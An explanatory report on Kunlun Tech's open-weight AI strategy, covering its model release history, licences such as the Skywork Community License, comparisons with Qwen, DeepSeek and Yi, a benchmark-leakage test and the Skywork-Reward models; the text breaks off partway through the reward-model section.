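# Kunlun Tech's open-weight strategy within China's open-source AI ecosystem

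## Which model weights has Kunlun Tech released, and why?

Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维, Kunlun Wanwei) is a Chinese internet company that trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange and earns most of its revenue abroad. According to its *About Us* page, it started in 2008 with web games and later acquired Opera, a browser company, and Star Group, an audio-based social network whose main product is the karaoke app StarMaker. Kunlun's AI division, called Skywork in English and Tiangong in Chinese, develops models for text, images, video, music and games. The company also runs the short-drama apps DramaWave and FreeReels, the music service Mureka and an office assistant named Skywork Super Agents. In 2025 its revenue rose 45% to 8.2 billion yuan, and it made a net loss of 1.59 billion yuan, according to the summary of its annual report (昆仑万维, 2026). It lost almost the same amount in 2024, after making a profit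 of 1.26 billion yuan in 2023.

Kunlun gives some of its AI models away and sells access to others. For the models it gives away, it mainly releases the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A strictly open-source model also has an approved open-source licence and comes with the data information and code needed to rebuild it. Everyday usage is looser. 谷 (2026) wrote in the *People's Daily* article *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* that open-sourcing a model mostly means opening its weights, and Kunlun's announcements use the term the same way.

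A company can instead offer a model through an API, an interface that lets customers use the model on the company's computers without receiving the weights. The company can then charge for each use and can change or withdraw the model, whereas a company that releases weights cannot take back copies that others have already downloaded.

Developers usually make a new model by taking an existing base model and improving its reasoning, behaviour or skill at some task through further training, known as post-training. Kunlun trained its early language models itself, but many of its later releases start from other companies' weights.

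### The release record

Kunlun says it open-sourced its first five projects on 15 December 2022, including a Chinese GPT-3-class model, a chatbot, SkyText and SkyMusic. It does not specify whether it released weights, code or both.

Skywork-13B, a Chinese and English language model with 13 billion parameters, followed in October 2023 and was a much fuller release. In *Skywork*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) published the base model, a chat version and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They also released more than 150 billion tokens (word fragments) of Chinese web text, about a fortieth of the corpus of more than 6 trillion tokens that Kunlun had assembled.

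| Date | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Five projects, including SkyText and SkyMusic | Text, chat and music |
| October 2023 | Skywork-13B | Language model |
| June 2024 | Skywork-MoE | Larger language model |
| Late 2024 | Skywork-Reward, Skywork-o1-Open | Reward models, which score other models' answers; reasoning models |
| February 2025 | SkyReels-V1 and A1 | Video; facial expression and movement |
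| March to July 2025 | Skywork-R1V, versions 1 to 3 | Reasoning about images and text |
| April 2025 | Skywork-OR1; SkyReels-V2 | Mathematics and code; long video |
| May 2025 | Matrix-Game | Playable generated worlds |
| During 2025 | Skywork-SWE-32B | Software engineering |
| July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2; UniPic | Reward models; image understanding, generation and editing |
| August 2025 | UniPic 2.0; Matrix-3D; Matrix-Game 2.0 | Images; 3D scenes; playable worlds |
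| January 2026 | SkyReels-V3 | Video |
| March 2026 | Matrix-Game 3.0 | Playable worlds with longer memory |
| October 2026 | Matrix-Game 4.0 | Generated graphics on top of a game engine |

Most of the 2025 dates are launch dates from Kunlun Tech's annual report. The company gives a separate date for releasing the weights only for SkyReels-V3.

In the same report, Kunlun counts 82 models and 14 datasets uploaded since 2023 to Hugging Face, the main international website for publishing weights. One model can account for several uploads. In March 2026, for example, Skywork's Hugging Face page had three entries for SkyReels-V3 and four for UniPic3. The figure for 2025 in the company's own history is "over 10 models", which is probably a better measure of the pace of releases.

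It is unclear whether Kunlun has released the weights of two models, Tiangong 3.0 and Skywork-R1V4. Kunlun announced Tiangong 3.0, which has 400 billion parameters, in April 2024 and called it open source. In March 2026, the list of model families on Skywork's Hugging Face page did not include it. The list also omitted Skywork-13B, which Kunlun did publish, so the omission proves little, but the claim that Tiangong 3.0 is open remains unconfirmed. Tiangong 3.2, whose launch in July 2026 凤凰网科技's *对标Claude* (2026) covered, is a version of Kunlun's agent product and is unrelated to Tiangong 3.0. Skywork-R1V4, an image-reasoning model from November 2025, has an entry on the page, but a Hugging Face entry can contain a description without any weights.

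### What Kunlun sells as a service

Kunlun's music models are its clearest closed line. Although the company opened SkyMusic in 2022, it has offered the Mureka models, from V6 in March 2025 to V9 a year later, through its own app and an API. It added V9.5 and a model called O3 in July 2026, according to 中财网's *昆仑万维世界模型3.5发布 AI多模态商业化提速* (2026). Skywork Super Agents, which produces documents, slides and spreadsheets on request, has been a commercial product since its launch in May 2025. A year later, Kunlun launched SkyClaw-v1.0, a language model for agents, which are programs that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Kunlun priced it at 0.5 yuan per million tokens, according to 雷峰网's *当 SkyClaw-v1.0 说「专攻 Agent」，它到底在卖什么？*.

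Kunlun launched its SkyReels-V3 video models in November 2025 and released their weights about two months later, in January 2026. The release consisted of one model that makes video from reference images, one that extends existing video and one that animates a figure from an audio track. About a month later, in February 2026, Kunlun launched SkyReels-V4, which replaced V3 as the company's best video model. V4 generates sound together with the picture, and Kunlun offered it through an API.

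Kunlun Tech's annual report, dated 24 April 2026, describes this sequence as a leap from leading in open source to leading the world in performance. It lists V1, A1, V2 and V3 among the open-sourced video models but gives only an API address for V4. Skywork's Hugging Face page also showed V3 but not V4 in mid-March. Whether Kunlun released the V4 weights later in the year is unconfirmed.

On 27 March 2026 Kunlun presented SkyReels-V4, Mureka V9 and Matrix-Game 3.0 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. 李 (2026), in *2026中关村论坛*, reported that all three were open for use. Only Matrix-Game 3.0 came with downloadable files, which Skywork's *Matrix-Game-3.0* page offers under a standard open-source licence. The other two were open only in the sense that customers could sign up to use them.

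Kunlun has kept its Matrix-Game models open. These are world models, which generate an environment that responds as a player moves through it. Kunlun launched version 3.5 in July 2026, according to 智东西's *Matrix-Game 3.5WAIC首发！开源世界模型一哥，这次要“造世界”不只是“拍视频* (2026), but it is unclear whether it also released the weights. It released version 4.0 on 15 October and open-sourced it the same day, according to a company statement in 第一财经's *昆仑万维发布消费级显卡视频大模型游戏并同步开源* (2026).

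The new version combines ordinary code with a video model. A game engine tracks the rules, the player's health and the position of every object, and draws a rough structural image. The video model then renders the finished picture over it. In *全球首款 ！中国团队把游戏世界模型塞进一张5090，还开源了*, an enthusiastic article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 一水 (2026) reported that the system runs at 60 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card, at a modest 480p. 一水 also wrote that few companies working on world models release both model and code, and that most open only a product, an API or a research demonstration.

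Kunlun continued to release open models after SkyReels-V4 and has not announced a change of policy. *昆仑万维三季报出炉* (2026), 每经网's summary of the company's third-quarter results, covers revenue and the plan to build drama, music and game platforms on Kunlun's models, but does not mention open releases.

### The reasons Kunlun gives

Wei and colleagues gave the earliest and most developed statement of motive in 2023. They complained that many organisations publish a model's weights but withhold what others would need to reproduce it, and they blamed commercialisation. They presented their own detailed disclosure as a call for "renewed transparency" and hoped for a research community whose progress would not be hampered by commercial considerations.

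With some models, Kunlun has been more open than the companies criticized in 2023 for releasing weights and little else. It has also published the training problems for Skywork-OR1 and the preference data for Skywork-Reward, which other researchers can use to train their own models. But it now offers customers several prominent models, including Mureka, only through an interface, so transparency is probably not its overriding aim.

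By 2026 Kunlun Tech's language had become more general. Its annual report states a commitment to "open sharing" and to making the technology widely accessible (开源共享、技术普惠). The report does not explain how releasing weights for free would benefit shareholders, or why the commitment applies to some models and not others.

According to 李's account of the March forum, Kunlun's leaders also gave no reason for opening weights. Both described a business that makes its money from content. Zhou Yahui, who heads the Tiangong AI business and is one of Kunlun's largest shareholders, spoke of connecting models to the production and distribution of content. Fang Han, Kunlun's chairman and chief executive, expected cheaper tools to let a billion creators make content for seven billion people.

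### Other possible reasons

That business is the best starting point for explaining the releases, because Kunlun gives up less by releasing weights than a company that lives from selling model access. 每经网 reported that revenue rose 54% to 8.94 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, with 4.32 billion coming from the Tiangong AI segment. The segment includes the drama apps, which sell episodes or show advertising. In *昆仑万维(300418)*, brokerage analysts 陈, 陈 and 赵 (2026) put the apps' gross receipts at close to $100 million in September alone, and AI-generated series at more than 95% of DramaWave's new titles that month. The company roughly broke even over the nine months, with a net profit of 3 million yuan after a loss of 665 million a year earlier.

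Viewers who pay for drama episodes do not care whether rival studios can download the model used to make them. Kunlun does not seem to regard exclusive use of its own video model as essential. SkyProduction, its drama-making tool introduced in March 2026, also uses video models from two competitors, ByteDance's Seedance and Kuaishou's Kling.

This explains why openness may cost Kunlun little, but not what Kunlun gains from it, and it fits some product lines better than others. Reward models and mathematical reasoning models have no obvious paying audience among Kunlun's customers, so Kunlun loses little income by releasing them. Matrix-Game could one day support a games business, but that business is still young. Kunlun sells Mureka's output directly to listeners, musicians and developers. SkyReels-V4 led two video rankings by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis at its launch,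 which made it easier to charge for. These cases suggest that Kunlun opens a model when it has no better way to earn from it, though it has not stated this as a policy. The early SkyReels releases don't fit this pattern well, because Kunlun already had a drama business when it gave them away. Neither does Matrix-Game 3.0, which Kunlun opened even though it describes the model as level with Google's Genie 3.

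Reputation is the best-documented benefit of Kunlun's open releases. Kunlun tells investors in its annual report that Hugging Face included it among 16 notable Chinese open-source AI developers in July 2025, alongside Alibaba and Tencent. Open weights also bring a mid-sized company attention it might not otherwise get, including in the foreign press. The Decoder's *Matrix-Game 2.0 provides an open source option to Deepmind's Genie 3* discusses Kunlun alongside one of the world's leading laboratories because Kunlun's model was free to download. Kunlun plainly values such recognition, but it is unclear whether it would have kept the weights closed without it.

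The hope of outside improvement is a harder explanation to support, because work by others would have to flow back to Kunlun. A group led by Saining Xie at New York University built Solaris, a multiplayer video world model, on top of Matrix-Game 2.0. Kunlun cites this in its annual report as proof of its influence, but does not mention using anything from Solaris in its own later versions. The journalist 一水 made a plausible guess that Kunlun benefits less directly, by letting developers try its approach to world models and find where it breaks, since nobody yet knows which approach will win.

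There is even less evidence about recruitment. Published models and papers give researchers a public record of their work, which may help Kunlun attract them. The company has written papers with Fudan University and held a research forum in August 2025 with speakers from large American companies and Chinese universities, but none of this is evidence that anyone joined because the weights were open.

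### Does openness pay in the long run?

Economists have tried to measure the return on openness for other companies. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They averaged six scores for each model's openness (weights, licence, data, architecture, and the freedom to fine-tune and to run it). They measured adoption by the number of new models developers built on it each month on Hugging Face.

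Their model has two stages. Owners first choose how open to be, and developers then choose which model to build on. An owner gains from openness in two ways: more developers today, who may buy related services, and a better model tomorrow, because the owner learns from what those developers do. At the level of openness an owner chooses, the cost of opening a little further should equal the sum of the two gains:

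marginal cost = short-run gain + long-run gain

Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-run gain covers less than half of the immediate cost. If the owners are acting rationally, something else must cover the rest, which Jamison and Yu estimate is the long-run gain. Among the individual owners they examined, only Qwen showed a clearly positive short-run return.

Openness attracts developers, but the effect shrinks as models get better. It falls to zero at about 0.43 on the study's quality scale, where the median observation is 0.17 and the best model reaches 0.58. The link from developers to a better next model is weaker. A hundred additional developers are associated with a rise of 0.05 in the quality of the next generation. The average model in that part of the sample had about 24 developers, which implies a gain of little more than 0.01.

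The cost estimates also rest on an assumption about the short-run value of an adopter, which Jamison and Yu fixed at 2.5. Because a company's costs of openness can't be observed, they inferred them by finding the costs that best reproduced how open companies chose to be. When they re-estimated the short-run value using those costs, they got 0.03. Repeating the procedure to make the two values agree was numerically unstable. The result is best read as an account of what profit-seeking owners would have to expect from the future to behave as they do, and it does not show that they have received it.

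Kunlun is not in the study's sample, and it differs from the companies that are. The study rates language models, while Kunlun's most prominent recent releases generate video and game worlds. The long-run gain depends on attracting many outside developers, so a company whose models attract few would gain little, however open it was. The related services Jamison and Yu have in mind are ones like hosting, which developers buy because they use the model. Kunlun's main related business is entertainment, whose customers may never have heard of Skywork.

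One point from the study does apply to Kunlun. A company can have a sound reason for an open release that loses money in the short run, so Kunlun's losses in 2024 and 2025 are not evidence that its releases were a mistake. The finding that openness attracts fewer extra developers as quality rises also fits Kunlun's decision to sell SkyReels-V4. It fits Matrix-Game less well, since Kunlun has kept releasing that series openly while claiming that it is among the best in the world.

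## What do the licences allow?

The permitted uses of Kunlun's weights depend on the licence. Kunlun has released some models under Apache 2.0, others under MIT, and several more, including Skywork-13B and SkyReels-V2, under its own Skywork Community License.

Apache 2.0 and MIT are licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source. Both let people use, alter, share and sell the material for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices. Apache 2.0 also includes an explicit patent licence and requires people to mark any files they change.

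### The Skywork Community License

Kunlun's own licence consists of a short notice in Chinese and English and a PDF with the full terms. In the notice, Skywork's *声明与协议/Terms and Conditions*, Kunlun forbids using the model for activities that threaten national or societal security or break the law. It also asks users not to put the model into an internet service without a security review and filing (备案, which the English version loosely translates as "records"). Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China already face similar requirements under national rules, so the condition probably adds little for them. It is harder to apply abroad because the notice does not specify who should carry out the review or which authority should receive the filing.

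Kunlun permits commercial use. The Chinese version of the notice adds that users don't need to apply further before using the model or its derivatives commercially, but the English version omits this sentence. Neither version mentions a fee or a limit on the size of the user's business.

Kunlun accepts no liability for problems that result from using the model, including data security issues, "public opinion risks" and any harm from people misleading, abusing or spreading it. The company says it did its utmost to use compliant training data, but that unforeseen problems may remain. A disclaimer like this protects Kunlun, at most, against people who accept the licence, so it does not bind a regulator or the victim of a fake video who never downloaded the model.

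Skywork used the same notice for Skywork-13B, a language model. For SkyReels-V2, it changed only the task label, from text generation to video generation. The notice therefore contains nothing specific to video, such as a rule on the likenesses of real people.

The notice also does not cover redistribution, the ownership of derivative models or which courts would hear a dispute. It leaves those matters to the PDF, which Skywork also distributes with the Skywork-13B weights. In *License Incompatibility*, the Hugging Face user qiuqiu666 described the full licence as non-transferable and non-sublicensable, with its own terms on attribution and modified versions. If that is right, someone who passes on a copy cannot grant rights over it, and the recipient needs permission from Kunlun. The exact wording of those clauses and the governing law remain unconfirmed.

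### Different models, different terms

| Release | Licence |
|---|---|
| Skywork-13B (2023) | Skywork Community License |
| Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Skywork Community License |
| SkyReels-V1, A1 and A2 (February to April 2025) | Apache 2.0 |
| SkyReels-V2 (April 2025) | Skywork Community License |
| Skywork-R1V, Matrix-3D, UniPic (2025) | MIT |
| UniPic3 (January 2026) | MIT |
| SkyReels-V3 (January 2026) | Unconfirmed |
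| Matrix-Game 3.0 (March 2026) | Apache 2.0 on Hugging Face, MIT on GitHub |

The terms vary even within one product line. On Hugging Face, where uploaders choose the licence label, Skywork's *SkyReels V1*, *SkyReels-A1* and *SkyReels-A2* are labelled Apache 2.0. Kunlun released A2 on 3 April 2025. Less than three weeks later, it released *SkyReels V2* under its own terms, with the label "other" and the licence name "skywork-license". It is unclear why V2 got a more restrictive licence than the models just before it.

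Among the 2026 releases, Skywork's *UniPic3-Teacher-Model* has an MIT label. Skywork released Matrix-Game 3.0 under Apache 2.0 on Hugging Face, but the GitHub repository, Skywork's *Matrix-Game* (2025), puts versions 1.0 to 3.0 under MIT. Kunlun may intend MIT for the code and Apache for the weights, but the repository applies MIT to the whole "project". Most users can ignore the discrepancy because both licences are permissive. A company worried about patents would want to know which one applies, since only Apache 2.0 includes an explicit patent licence.

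The licence for SkyReels-V3 is less clear. Skywork's *SkyReels V3* (2026) mentions no licence. In March 2026 Skywork's GitHub page also showed no licence label beside V3, although it showed MIT beside UniPic, Skywork-R1V, Matrix-3D and Matrix-Game. SkyReels-V2, which has a custom licence, had no label there either, so V3 may well have the same licence. If V3 has no licence, Kunlun's publishing the files would not by itself give a business permission to use them. The terms of Matrix-Game 4.0, from October 2026, are also unconfirmed.

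Skywork's *R1V4* also has an MIT label, although Kunlun may never have published the model's weights. A contributor deleted the line on the page that said the project had an open-source licence, but the MIT label stayed.

### What is missing from SkyReels-V2

Even the most generous licence covers only the material a company publishes. The European Open Source AI Index checks how much of a model its developers have made available, using 14 criteria that range from training data to documentation. According to the index's *SkyReels* entry, Kunlun published the V2 weights, a preprint that documents the hardware in detail, and a model card, which is a standard description of a model and how to use it.

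Much of what an outsider would need to rebuild V2 is missing. Kunlun named two training datasets, Koala-36M and HumanVid, but also used a lot of other material, some of which it collected itself. Its GitHub repository has the code for running the model but not for training it. The index's reviewers also found no datasheet describing the training data and no peer-reviewed paper. They marked the licence down because the Open Source Initiative has not approved it.

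SkyReels-V2 is therefore open-weight but not open-source in the strict sense. An Apache licence alone would not make it open-source, because the full data and training code would still be missing. A model can also be more open in its disclosure than in its licence. Kunlun published Skywork-13B's training checkpoints and part of its data, yet released the model under the same custom licence.

### How a base model's licence binds its derivatives

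Fine-tuning a model produces an altered copy of the original weights. The developer needs permission to make and distribute that copy, which may come with conditions. The developer can usually add terms for its own contribution, but it cannot give users rights that the base model's owner has withheld.

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which covers Qwen2.5-72B, lets developers put "additional or different" terms on a derivative model, even on the model as a whole. They must still meet Alibaba's conditions, which include giving recipients a copy of the original agreement, keeping its copyright notice and marking changed files. A new licence label is therefore not a breach in itself, but it becomes a problem when the new terms displace the original ones or grant more rights than the original terms allow.

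Kunlun built Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released it under the Skywork Community License. A user named qiuqiu666 argued on the model's Hugging Face page that this conflicted with Meta's licence. According to the user, anyone who redistributes a Llama derivative must keep Meta's licence and attribution, pass on its acceptable use policy and add no incompatible restrictions. Businesses above a certain size also need a separate licence from Meta, which a company could miss if it saw only Kunlun's permission for commercial use.

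As a fix, the user suggested that Kunlun add Meta's licence and a notice of the model's origin, and state that its own terms apply only to its own components. By July 2025 nobody had replied.

The post is one user's paraphrase of the licence, not a legal finding, and qiuqiu666 invited correction. Kunlun did not hide the model's origin, since "Llama-3.1" is part of its name. But the objection is reasonable on one point, because users can't tell from the name which of Meta's conditions still apply to them.

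By contrast, Kunlun's Apache 2.0 label for SkyReels-V1 appears to be looser than the base model's licence. Skywork describes V1 as a version of Tencent's HunyuanVideo that it fine-tuned on roughly ten million film and television clips. Apache 2.0 applies worldwide, but Tencent's community licence for another Hunyuan model grants rights only within a "Territory" that excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Tencent put the same exclusion at the top of its January licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 (Tencent, 2025) and repeated it in September for Hunyuan Image 3.0 (Tencent, 2025).

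Tencent released HunyuanVideo in December 2024, weeks before Hunyuan 3D 2.0, so the HunyuanVideo licence very probably has the same exclusion. If it does, a studio in Paris that relied on the Apache label would have Kunlun's permission to use SkyReels-V1 but not Tencent's permission to use the HunyuanVideo weights it is built on. Kunlun could face a problem too, because Tencent's terms forbid licensees to "encourage or permit" others to violate them. A private agreement between the two companies would resolve this, but the SkyReels-V1 page mentions none.

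The Hunyuan case is more serious for users than the Llama case. A European who relies on the Apache label on SkyReels-V1 may have no right to use the model at all, while someone who follows Kunlun's terms for the Llama model may overlook a few of Meta's conditions, most of which are easy to meet.

### How other Chinese developers license their models

DeepSeek has moved from a custom licence to the standard MIT licence. Tencent Cloud's *开源软件信息* (2026) reproduces the DeepSeek License Agreement of October 2023, which also covered the original DeepSeek-V3. The agreement required developers of derivative models to pass DeepSeek's use restrictions on to their own users. Alibaba Cloud's *开源模型协议条款说明* lists MIT as the licence DeepSeek later chose for its reasoning model R1 and its main models from V3.1 to V4. DeepSeek also used MIT for the smaller R1 models it made from Qwen weights.

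Alibaba has released most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but kept custom terms for some. Under the licence for Qwen2.5-72B, a business whose product has more than 100 million monthly active users must ask Alibaba Cloud for a separate licence before using the model commercially. Developers who use the model or its output to improve another model they distribute must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation. Anyone who sues over an alleged infringement by the model loses the right to use it. Chinese law governs the agreement, and the courts in Hangzhou have exclusive jurisdiction.

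01.AI, the company behind the Yi models, used its own community licence before switching to Apache 2.0 in 2024. Moonshot AI uses a modified MIT licence for its Kimi K2 models. The modification requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi K2 name.

Kunlun's MIT and Apache models are as easy to use as DeepSeek's, at least where the base model's licence permits it. The notice for the Skywork Community License has no threshold for large companies, so the licence may suit them better than Alibaba's custom one. But it also has a condition on internet services that could affect even a small start-up, and Alibaba's licence has no equivalent. Kunlun adopted its custom licence for SkyReels-V2 three months after DeepSeek chose MIT for R1, when standard licences were becoming more common among Kunlun's rivals.

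### How far can a licence restrain users?

A licence gives the model's developer a legal claim against people who break the terms, but no technical control over their copies. Under the Qwen agreement, for example, Alibaba Cloud can end the licence of a user who breaches it, and the user must then delete the model, but the company cannot check whether a copy on a private computer has been deleted. To enforce the clause, it would have to discover the breach, identify the user, win a case in Hangzhou and possibly persuade a foreign court to recognise the judgment. Many countries have also not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which could weaken a claim against someone who never agreed to the licence.

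Kunlun would face the same difficulties. On Ollama, a platform for running models on one's own computer, a third party has published an altered copy of a Skywork-o1-Open model and included Kunlun's licence notice. But anyone could remove the notice in seconds and still have a working model.

Licences have more effect on established businesses. A bank or film studio has lawyers who read the terms, it has assets that a court could seize, and its customers may ask where its models came from. Cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face can also take down a copy after a complaint. But even a publicly listed company may feel little pressure when the only complaint comes from a user such as qiuqiu666, who has no rights in the model and so, unlike Meta, could not enforce the Llama licence against Kunlun.

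Kunlun's choice of licence probably has little effect on misuse. MIT and Apache 2.0 contain no restrictions on harmful use, so Kunlun has no licence claim against someone who misuses Matrix-Game 3.0 but keeps the required notices. Kunlun would have a licence claim over misuse of SkyReels-V2, but someone willing to commit fraud with a video model already risks prosecution and is unlikely to be deterred by a licence dispute.

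## How do Kunlun's models compare with Qwen, DeepSeek and Yi, and who uses them?

In 2023 Kunlun trained its own language model and compared it with Alibaba's Qwen. By 2025 it was building its main open reasoning, coding and reward models on weights from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. Its models are downloaded far less than the leading Chinese ones, although its reward models became a common starting point for other researchers.

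### Skywork-13B as a competitor

Kunlun trained Skywork-13B from scratch on 3.2 trillion tokens, mostly English and Chinese text, using 512 Nvidia A800 chips for 39 days. Nearly all of the training data was general text, but in a final stage of about 130 billion tokens, roughly a fifth came from a collection of exercises and solutions, many of them in science, mathematics and programming.

Wei and colleagues reported scores of 62.1% on MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and 55.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both scores were higher than those of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 models of the same size, but their table did not include Qwen.

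Kunlun compared Skywork-13B with Qwen on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The test used Chinese web pages published after 1 September 2023, which were too recent to be in Skywork's training data. Skywork-13B had an average perplexity of 9.42, slightly better than Qwen-14B's 9.67, though Qwen-14B did better on texts about games. Yi and DeepSeek's general language models came out shortly afterwards, so the comparison did not include them.

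### A test for benchmark leakage

A model can do well on a benchmark because its developer trained it on the same questions. Wei and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring each model's loss on three sets of problems: the official GSM8K training and test sets, and a new reference set that GPT-4 wrote in the same style. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A lower loss means better prediction.

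A model that has seen none of the problems should have about the same loss on the training, test and reference sets. If a model's loss is much lower on the training set than on the test set, its developer probably trained it on the training set or very similar data. A lower loss on the test set than on the reference set suggests that the test problems leaked into the training data.

| Model | Loss on training set | Loss on test set | Loss on reference set |
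|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 |

Skywork-13B has almost equal losses on the GSM8K training set, the test set and the reference set. Qwen-14B has the largest gap between training and test loss, at 0.61. Training on the GSM8K training set is legitimate, since that is the set's purpose, but it makes comparisons with models that haven't used it unfair. Aquila2-34B's results are the most suspicious, because its loss is 0.51 lower on the test set than on the reference set.

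The test has two weaknesses. The problems GPT-4 wrote may be easier or harder to predict than the originals, which would shift the reference loss. The test also doesn't detect training on similar problems from elsewhere, because that lowers all three losses together.

The second weakness also affects Skywork-13B. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that many of the exercises in its final training stage were closely related to popular benchmarks. When they trained an early checkpoint on 1 billion tokens from these exercises, its GSM8K score rose from 6.9% to 40.7%, while its predictions of ordinary web text got worse. Skywork-13B shows little sign of having memorised GSM8K, but training on similar exercises probably raised its score a lot.

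### Building on other companies' weights

| Kunlun release | Starting weights |
|---|---|
| Skywork-13B (2023) | None |
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| SkyReels-V1 (2025) | Tencent's HunyuanVideo |
| Skywork-OR1 (2025) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
| Skywork-SWE-32B (2025) | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
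| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 |

Kunlun built Skywork-OR1 on models from two other developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba trained the original Qwen models, and DeepSeek trained them further on answers from its reasoning model, R1, a method called distillation. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek released six distilled models, four based on Qwen and two on Llama. Kunlun improved the Qwen versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters through reinforcement learning.

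In this training, the model makes several attempts at a mathematics or coding problem, and a program gives each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The program then compares each attempt's reward with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If a quarter of the attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Problems that the model always or never solves give no signal, so Kunlun's researchers removed these. They also found that the model did worse when it settled too early on a narrow range of answers, and they tried to prevent this.

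*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that Kunlun's training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on two mathematics contests and a coding benchmark from 57.8% to 72.8%. Kunlun's contribution was substantial, but the model it started from already achieved about four fifths of the final score. The trained model beat DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on the contests and roughly matched them on coding. Kunlun released the training code and problems, so others could repeat the training.

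Kunlun's main contribution to Skywork-SWE-32B was data. Zeng, Li and colleagues (*Skywork-SWE*, 2025) collected about 147,000 code changes that had fixed reported problems in public Python projects. They kept 10,169 for which they could rebuild the software and confirm that at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. They excluded projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 real software problems they planned to test the model on.

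Kunlun then had other companies' models attempt the tasks, with up to 100 steps each, and kept the attempts whose final code passed all the tests. DeepSeek and Qwen models produced just over half of the 8,447 successful attempts, and OpenAI's and Google's models produced most of the rest. Kunlun trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 8,209 of them, so both the starting weights and the successful attempts used for training came from other developers' models.

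Kunlun's Skywork-SWE-32B solved 38.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 6.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which has about twenty times as many parameters, solved 38.8%. But Mistral's Devstral, a smaller open model, solved 46.8%. Kunlun's model reached 47.0% only when it made eight attempts at each problem and a second model chose among them.

These were good results for a small open model in June 2025, but they are now far behind those of the best closed models, which could solve about 80% of SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year.

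The saving in computing power helps explain why Kunlun changed its approach. Training Skywork-13B took about 480,000 chip-hours, while the final training of Skywork-SWE-32B took 96 (eight Nvidia H800 chips for 12 hours). The comparison is rough, because the H800 is faster than the chips used for Skywork-13B and the second figure leaves out the computing power used to generate the examples. Even so, a company of Kunlun's size could run many projects like Skywork-SWE-32B with the computing power needed for one like Skywork-13B.

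### Kunlun's strategy beside those of its rivals

Alibaba wants Qwen to be the model that other developers build on. *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a family of models in many sizes and for many tasks, which Alibaba updates often and develops alongside its cloud services and chips. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 of Llama and 6,000 of DeepSeek. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, also describes Qwen as the largest model ecosystem on Hugging Face.

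DeepSeek concentrates on a few very capable models. It has more followers on Hugging Face than any other organisation but far fewer derivatives than Qwen, probably in part because few developers can afford to retrain a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Competitors have also adopted DeepSeek's version of the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each token and so costs less to run.

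01.AI, which made its name with the Yi models, has largely left this competition. Its chief executive, Kai-Fu Lee, told Bloomberg in November 2025 that it had switched to building on the best open models from other companies, naming DeepSeek and Qwen. He thought it more prudent for smaller companies to develop applications, because they could not raise even a tenth of OpenAI's funding. 01.AI now sells businesses AI agents that they can run on their own computers.

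In language models, Kunlun is most like 01.AI, since both improve models that larger companies paid to train. It differs from 01.AI in that it has published many of its improved versions, still develops its own music model, Mureka, and sells entertainment more than business software. Unlike Alibaba, it has no large cloud business that would profit when developers adopt its models.

The leading Chinese language models are now much larger than anything Kunlun is known to have released. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 in July 2026 and promised to release the weights of the full 2.4-trillion-parameter model, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). DeepSeek's current series is V4. Both companies also compete with Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 ranked third in Artificial Analysis's overall tests in July, behind two closed American models.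 Comparing Kunlun with these companies is therefore most useful in specialised areas, such as reward models.

### The Skywork-Reward models

The Skywork-Reward series is the clearest example of other researchers adopting Kunlun's work. Developers can use a reward model's scores to choose the best of several answers to the same question, or to train another model to give better answers.

Kunlun trains its reward models on preference pairs, each consisting of a question, a better answer and a worse one. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

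P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the model gives an 88% probability that A is better. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the answer marked as better.

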